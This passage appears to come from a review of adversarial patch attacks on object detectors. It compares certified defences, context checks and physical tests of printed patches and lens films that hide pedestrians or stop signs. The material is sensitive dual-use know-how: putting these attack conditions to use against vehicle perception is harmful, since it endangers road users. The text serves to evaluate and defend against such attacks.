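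Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues tested both systems with a square patch covering 1% of the picture. They call a patch "far" if it is more than 10% of the picture's height and width away from the object, and "over" if any of its pixels lie inside the object's box. The table gives certified recall in per cent, with YOLOR, a one-stage detector, as the ordinary detector:

| System | VOC: far | VOC: close | VOC: over | COCO: far | COCO: close | COCO: over |
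|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker, any class | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| ObjectSeeker, correct class | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

ObjectSeeker set the confidence thresholds so that the systems found 80% of the objects in clean VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images. A certified recall of 58.9% for distant patches is therefore high. Certified recall for these patches was 68.0% on VOC with a two-stage detector built on a Swin Transformer. ObjectSeeker lowered YOLOR's AP on clean images by only about one point on each dataset.

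Saha and colleagues' patches cover almost 6% of the picture rather than 1%. This makes little difference for patches away from the object, because certified recall for far and close patches barely changed as Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues increased the patch size to 10%. A line can separate a distant pedestrian from a large patch almost as easily as from a small one.

The guarantee is narrower than the word "certified" may suggest:

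- It covers missed objects but not false boxes, so an attacker may still make the system report a pedestrian on the wall.
- An object counts as found if a box covers any part of it. With an IoU of at least 0.5 as the requirement, a variant of the system reached about 50% on VOC and 40% on COCO for distant patches.
- It assumes a single patch. With two patches of 0.5% each, a version that combines pairs of masks certified 51.7% of objects for far patches, but only 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for patches over the object, on a sample of 200 pictures and a small fraction of the possible positions.

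Running the detector on 120 extra pictures also takes a lot of computation. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, the system took 40 milliseconds per VOC picture (25 frames per second). DetectorGuard took about 54 milliseconds with two processors.

Masking could also test what caused a miss. If the detector finds the pedestrian again once the mask hides the patch, something in the masked area caused the miss. But the mask also hides ordinary surroundings, which can affect detection too, as the experiments with pasted objects show, so an evaluator would need to apply the same mask to the picture without the patch. Certified recall does not include this comparison, so it does not measure how often a distant patch hides objects from an undefended detector.

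### Objects that do not fit the scene

Some defences use more context instead of less. The context check by Li, Zhu and colleagues starts with the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes. An additional network updates each region's features with information from the other regions and from the whole scene. It uses numbers called gates to control how much of this information to add. A region's features and gate values together form its context profile.

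Li, Zhu and colleagues then train an auto-encoder for each class, including background. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses a profile and tries to reconstruct it. The one for speed limit signs is trained only on profiles of speed limit signs. If a patch makes Faster R-CNN label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, this auto-encoder should reconstruct the region's profile poorly, because the profile is still that of a stop sign, perhaps with a zebra crossing nearby. The method treats a region with a large reconstruction error as suspicious.

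A hidden pedestrian would appear as a region that the detector labels as background but whose profile does not look like background. For digital attacks that hide an object, the check's area under the ROC curve was 0.981 on VOC and 0.984 on COCO. It was still 0.976 on both datasets when the check used only the region's features, without the gate values. Those features already contain some information from the surroundings, so this comparison does not show how well the check would work without any context.

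The gate values helped more with misclassified stop signs. At a threshold where the check wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean regions, it caught 54% of 1,000 attacked signs with the gate values and 33% without them.

In all of these tests, however, the altered pixels were on the object or region under attack. A patch on the wall may change the context itself. In one example, an attack made the detector misclassify a horse, and the check also flagged an untouched person nearby. Li, Zhu and colleagues say this rarely happens, but it shows that an error in one place can affect the check in another. A distant patch might therefore trigger an alert at the pedestrian's position, or it might equally make her absence look normal. The researchers assume the attacker has full access to Faster R-CNN but do not mention access to the auto-encoders.

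## Printed patches and physical scenes

Most of the patches in the experiments so far existed only in image files. A physical patch has to be printed and captured by a camera before it reaches the detector. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, the light changes during the day, and a camera in a passing car records the patch from a different distance and angle in every frame. Yuan and Zhang call robustness to such variation a central challenge for physical attacks.

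### Hiding objects that the paper does not touch

Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and filmed it in natural light with a standard webcam while YOLOv3 ran in real time. The detector stopped detecting objects that the paper did not cover, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. The effect was weaker on objects farther away. When the patch was at the side of the picture, Lee and Kolter had to enlarge it to hide distant objects, and it failed on objects detected with high enough confidence, presumably because their scores stayed above the threshold.

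Lee and Kolter's demonstration shows that a printed patch can hide objects it does not touch, but not how often. They do not count frames or objects, measure distances, or compare the patch with a blank sheet of paper. A detector running on live video sometimes loses objects for no obvious reason, so without that comparison nobody can tell how many of the losses the patch caused. Still, a few clear cases are enough to show that the attack can work with printable colours and without lining the patch up exactly with the camera's pixels. They also suggest that the method hides objects from YOLOv3, which Labarbarie and colleagues' re-measurement on YOLOv2 left open.

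Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) provide better evidence for this in *Breaking the Illusion*. They used Lee and Kolter's method against YOLOv3 in one indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. The patch was 10% to 30% as wide as the image, so that it would not overlap the objects. Most of their results are mAP scores, but for the tennis racket they recorded the detector's confidence while digitally moving the patch around the image. The patch lowered the confidence when it was close to the racket and stopped working at a distance of about 400 pixels. A false box on the patch cannot explain a drop in the racket's own confidence, so this is direct evidence of a contextual effect, though only for one object in one scene.

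If the pictures were as wide as the webcam's video (1,280 pixels) and the patch was its default quarter of that width, the 400-pixel range was only 1.25 times the width of the patch. At the same ratio, a poster one metre wide would stop affecting pedestrians beside it 1.25 metres from its edge. A poster closer to the camera than the pedestrians would look larger and affect pedestrians farther from it.

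The racket was also harder to hide than the other objects. Schack and colleagues think this is because rackets are rare in COCO, which has about 5,000 examples of them compared with more than 250,000 of people. Lee and Kolter's observation about confident detections may also explain this, since in separate tests with YOLOv5 the racket had the highest confidence of all the objects without a patch, at 0.915.

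### Printed patches and their digital copies

Schack and colleagues also compared the printed patch with a digital copy pasted into a picture of the same scene:

| Change | Printed patch | Digital copy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger patch | Stronger effect | Same trend, but stronger overall |
| Patch tilted away from the camera | Works up to about 40° | Same limit, but stronger overall |
| Patch rotated within the picture | Fails beyond about 20° | Same limit, but stronger overall |
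| Brighter scene, fixed exposure | Fails when the picture is overexposed | Hardly changes |
| Coloured light | Fails at hues between 200° and 300° (roughly blue to magenta) | Slightly disturbed between 150° and 200° |

Digital tests therefore predicted the effects of size and angle fairly well, but not those of light. The patch also worked at larger angles than it was probably trained on, since Lee and Kolter simulated tilts of up to 5° and rotations within the picture of up to 10°. For a patch on a wall, the limit on tilt matters more than the limit on rotation, because the attacker can hang the paper straight, but a camera in a passing car records it at an increasingly steep angle.

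In an overexposed picture, the brightest pixels reach the maximum value and the camera loses the differences between them. The printed pattern and its effect then disappear, and mAP returns to its value without a patch. Schack and colleagues deliberately fixed the exposure time to cause overexposure, and a camera that adjusts its exposure would avoid some of it. Darker scenes made little difference.

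To imitate coloured light digitally, they trained a small neural network to find the changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that best turned the ordinary picture into the one under the lamp. In their main example, mAP was 0.14 with these digital changes and 0.4 under the real lamp, so the patch reduced detection accuracy much less in the room than on the computer. They describe this as a discrepancy of about 64%. But they had only 28 pictures to train and test the network, and part of the gap probably comes from its imperfect imitation of the light.

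Another digital test used a low-pass filter to remove fine detail from the picture. The patch had no effect when too little detail remained. Distance from the camera also removes detail, so a patch beside a road may start to work only when the car is already close.

These results all come from one static indoor scene. Schack and colleagues note that they did not test weather, outdoor light, movement or other printing materials.

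### False detections in public places

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) provides 1,011 photographs, each containing one printed patch optimised to make a detector report an object that isn't there. Each of the 60 patches targets one of ten objects, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. The patches were printed 10 inches (25 cm) wide, and 20 volunteers photographed them with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors.

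They counted a patch as successful if it produced at least one box with a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.1 with the patch. They ignored boxes more than twice as large as the patch, since those might belong to a real object behind it, such as a bench. The table gives the percentage of successful patches when the detector was the one that they were optimised for:

| Detector | Intended class, digital | Intended class, photographed | Any class, digital | Any class, photographed |
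|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

False detections survive printing, but they become much less frequent, especially for the class that the attacker chose. Patch size contributed to this drop, along with printing and lighting. The patches filled 5% to 25% of the digital pictures but only about 2% of a typical photograph, and larger patches worked better in both. Among patches that filled less than 10% of the picture, those made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended class in 7% of digital pictures and 15% of photographs, so size may account for that detector's whole drop in the intended class. In the same group, the rate of false detections of any class still fell from 80% to 41%, although the photographed patches were mostly smaller there too.

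The rates that count detections of any class also include some boxes that have little to do with the attack. The detectors often labelled the patches as kites, which Braunegg and colleagues suspect was due to the bright colours, and they also labelled round patches as doughnuts and frisbees. A colourful piece of card without any adversarial content might get the same labels, but the collection has no photographs of one. Detections of the intended class are better evidence, because a detector would rarely label a random pattern as a suitcase.

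Some patches also worked on detectors they were not made for. Patches optimised on SSD made Faster R-CNN detect the intended class in 14% of photographs, compared with 6% for SSD itself. Patches optimised on Faster R-CNN did not make SSD detect the intended class in any photographs.

Braunegg and colleagues did not count missed objects, and nobody can count them directly from the collection because the patch is the only labelled object in each photograph. Even if everything else were labelled, the collection has no photograph of the same scene without the patch, so an evaluator could not tell which objects the detector would have found otherwise. Filling in the patch digitally would give an approximate comparison.

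### Patches around and beside aircraft

In *CBA* (Contextual Background Attack), Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the target uncovered and changed its surroundings. They optimised a printed background with an aircraft-shaped gap, so that the pattern surrounds the aircraft. For the physical tests, they photographed 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale and recorded each detector's confidence in each one, counting anything below 0.2 as zero.

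With a background optimised for the detector under test, ten of the 16 detectors in the detailed results found none of the 18 aircraft. The highest average confidence on any detector was 0.438. The attack also hid all the aircraft in tests with different lighting and viewing angles.

The pattern covers no part of the aircraft, so this counts as a contextual effect. But the pattern touches the aircraft's outline on all sides and fills much of the box that the detector should draw, so the result is little evidence of how a patch on a wall would affect the detection of a pedestrian some distance away. Lian and colleagues claim that their patches hide objects both on and outside the pattern. In their example photograph, however, the detector still finds the unmodified aircraft next to the hidden ones. They do not count these unmodified aircraft, so the photograph doesn't prove that the effect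 is limited to the target, but it doesn't support their claim that the effect spreads either.

Their comparison with an older method, APPA, is more relevant to distant objects. APPA can place a patch beside each aircraft. With such patches, average confidence stayed between 0.60 and 0.97. The results do not include average confidence without a patch, so these figures alone do not show whether the patches had any effect.

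Lian and colleagues also tested the detectors with a patch made for one of them, the small detector YOLOv5n, and these results can partly replace the missing control. If the content of a patch beside an aircraft matters, a patch made for the detector under test should lower confidence more than the YOLOv5n patch. This happened on 14 of the 15 other detectors that appear in both sets of results, and the average difference across all 15 was about 0.06. The effect was much larger for one aircraft. Ten of the 16 detectors stopped detecting it when the patch was made for them, but only one of 16 did with the YOLOv5n patch. One detector differs between the two sets.

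This suggests that printed patches beside an object can hide it but usually don't. It also agrees with Labarbarie and colleagues' digital result that the effect on untouched objects depends heavily on the detector's weights. The comparison is imperfect because the patch made for YOLOv5n may have lowered confidence too, which would make the true effect larger than 0.06. Small differences in how the researchers arranged the models could also have changed some scores.

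### A patch on the camera lens

In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) measured detection of other objects as well as the target. They printed a few blurred, coloured ovals on transparent film and stuck it to a webcam lens to make YOLOv5 miss stop signs but still detect everything else. Most of the loss function rewards lower scores for stop signs. A smaller term penalises any change in confidence for other classes, such as people, cars and traffic lights.

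For the physical test, they pointed the webcam at a computer screen that played driving videos. They used the detector's output without a film as the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of these objects that the detector missed with each film at a threshold of 0.4:

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27 | 21.54 |
| Random ovals | 20.57 | 19.27 |
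| Plain red | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| Plain cyan | 98.9 | 81.6 |

The random ovals, which serve as a control, show that any film of this kind would cause about half of the missed stop signs and nearly all of the other missed objects. Optimisation raised the miss rate by about 22 percentage points for stop signs but only 2 for other objects, so the attack was quite selective. Zolfi and colleagues also noticed that in most scenes the detector did find the sign, but so late that a car would have little time to react.

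This measurement is missing for patches on walls, but the film is a different kind of attack. It lies in front of the whole scene, and its ovals can tint any object behind them, so they may have tinted the stop signs that were missed. The attacker also needs access to the camera. The test used a real printer and lens, but the scenes were videos on a screen.

The film also transferred to other detectors better than the corner patches in Labarbarie and colleagues' tests. Although it was optimised on YOLOv5, it lowered Faster R-CNN's AP for stop signs from 94.31% to 54.53% in digital pictures. The effect of large, soft spots of colour probably depends less on a network's exact weights than the effect of fine patterns does.

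### Recent tests with people and vehicles

Several physical tests from 2025 and 2026 use more realistic scenes, but they put the patch on the target. Cao and colleagues attached a sheet of A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from inside a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but missed them when the patch was printed on it. The blank sheet makes this a better-controlled test than Lee and Kolter's, and the same setup would work equally well with the paper on a wall.

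*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports high success rates for patches worn in front of a camera, but only at distances up to 1.5 metres. A driver needs to know about a pedestrian much earlier. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports that even the best printed patches remained sensitive to lighting and to the wearer's pose and position. In physical tests on detectors they were not made for, the patches performed too poorly for the researchers to report the results. Jiang and colleagues used an unmanned ground vehicle, and their patch is also on the object it is meant to hide.

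*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) avoids the gap between digital and physical tests by optimising the patch on camera recordings instead of simulated pictures. A projector casts the patch onto the target while a camera records the result, so the training includes the effects of the light, the surface and the camera. An attacker could in principle project onto a wall and optimise the patch to affect the detection of people nearby, but the method assumes a static target with a suitable surface.

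The researchers could easily adapt these tests to measure contextual effects. They could have a second pedestrian stand beside the one with the patch and count how often the detector missed each of them, with the patch and with a blank sheet in its place.

### Evidence from systems in use

Only one of these experiments involved a driving system on sale to the public. Zolfi and colleagues put plain coloured film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With red film, the car's driver-assistance system did not detect a stop sign, and with cyan film it displayed a red traffic light as green. They had not optimised either film, and both tinted the whole image. The test shows that a production system can fail when someone tampers with its camera, but it is not evidence about printed patches in the scene.

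A convincing case of a patch that hides distant objects from a system in use would need more than a missed pedestrian and a strange poster nearby. Detectors miss pedestrians without any patch, and a car passes many posters. An investigator would need the following records:

- the original camera frames from before, during and after the time when the patch was in view, with the exposure settings
- the version of the detector, and all its boxes and scores, including those below the threshold
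- the printed patch itself, or a good photograph of it, and its position relative to the camera and the missed object
- the data from other sensors and the actions of the vehicle, because radar or tracking may make up for an object that the camera misses

With these records, an engineer could check whether the patch caused the miss by rerunning the same version of the detector on the saved frames, first with the patch masked and then with an equal area masked elsewhere. The engineer could also drive past the same spot with the original patch, a blank sheet and a sheet of random noise in turn to see whether the effect was repeatable.
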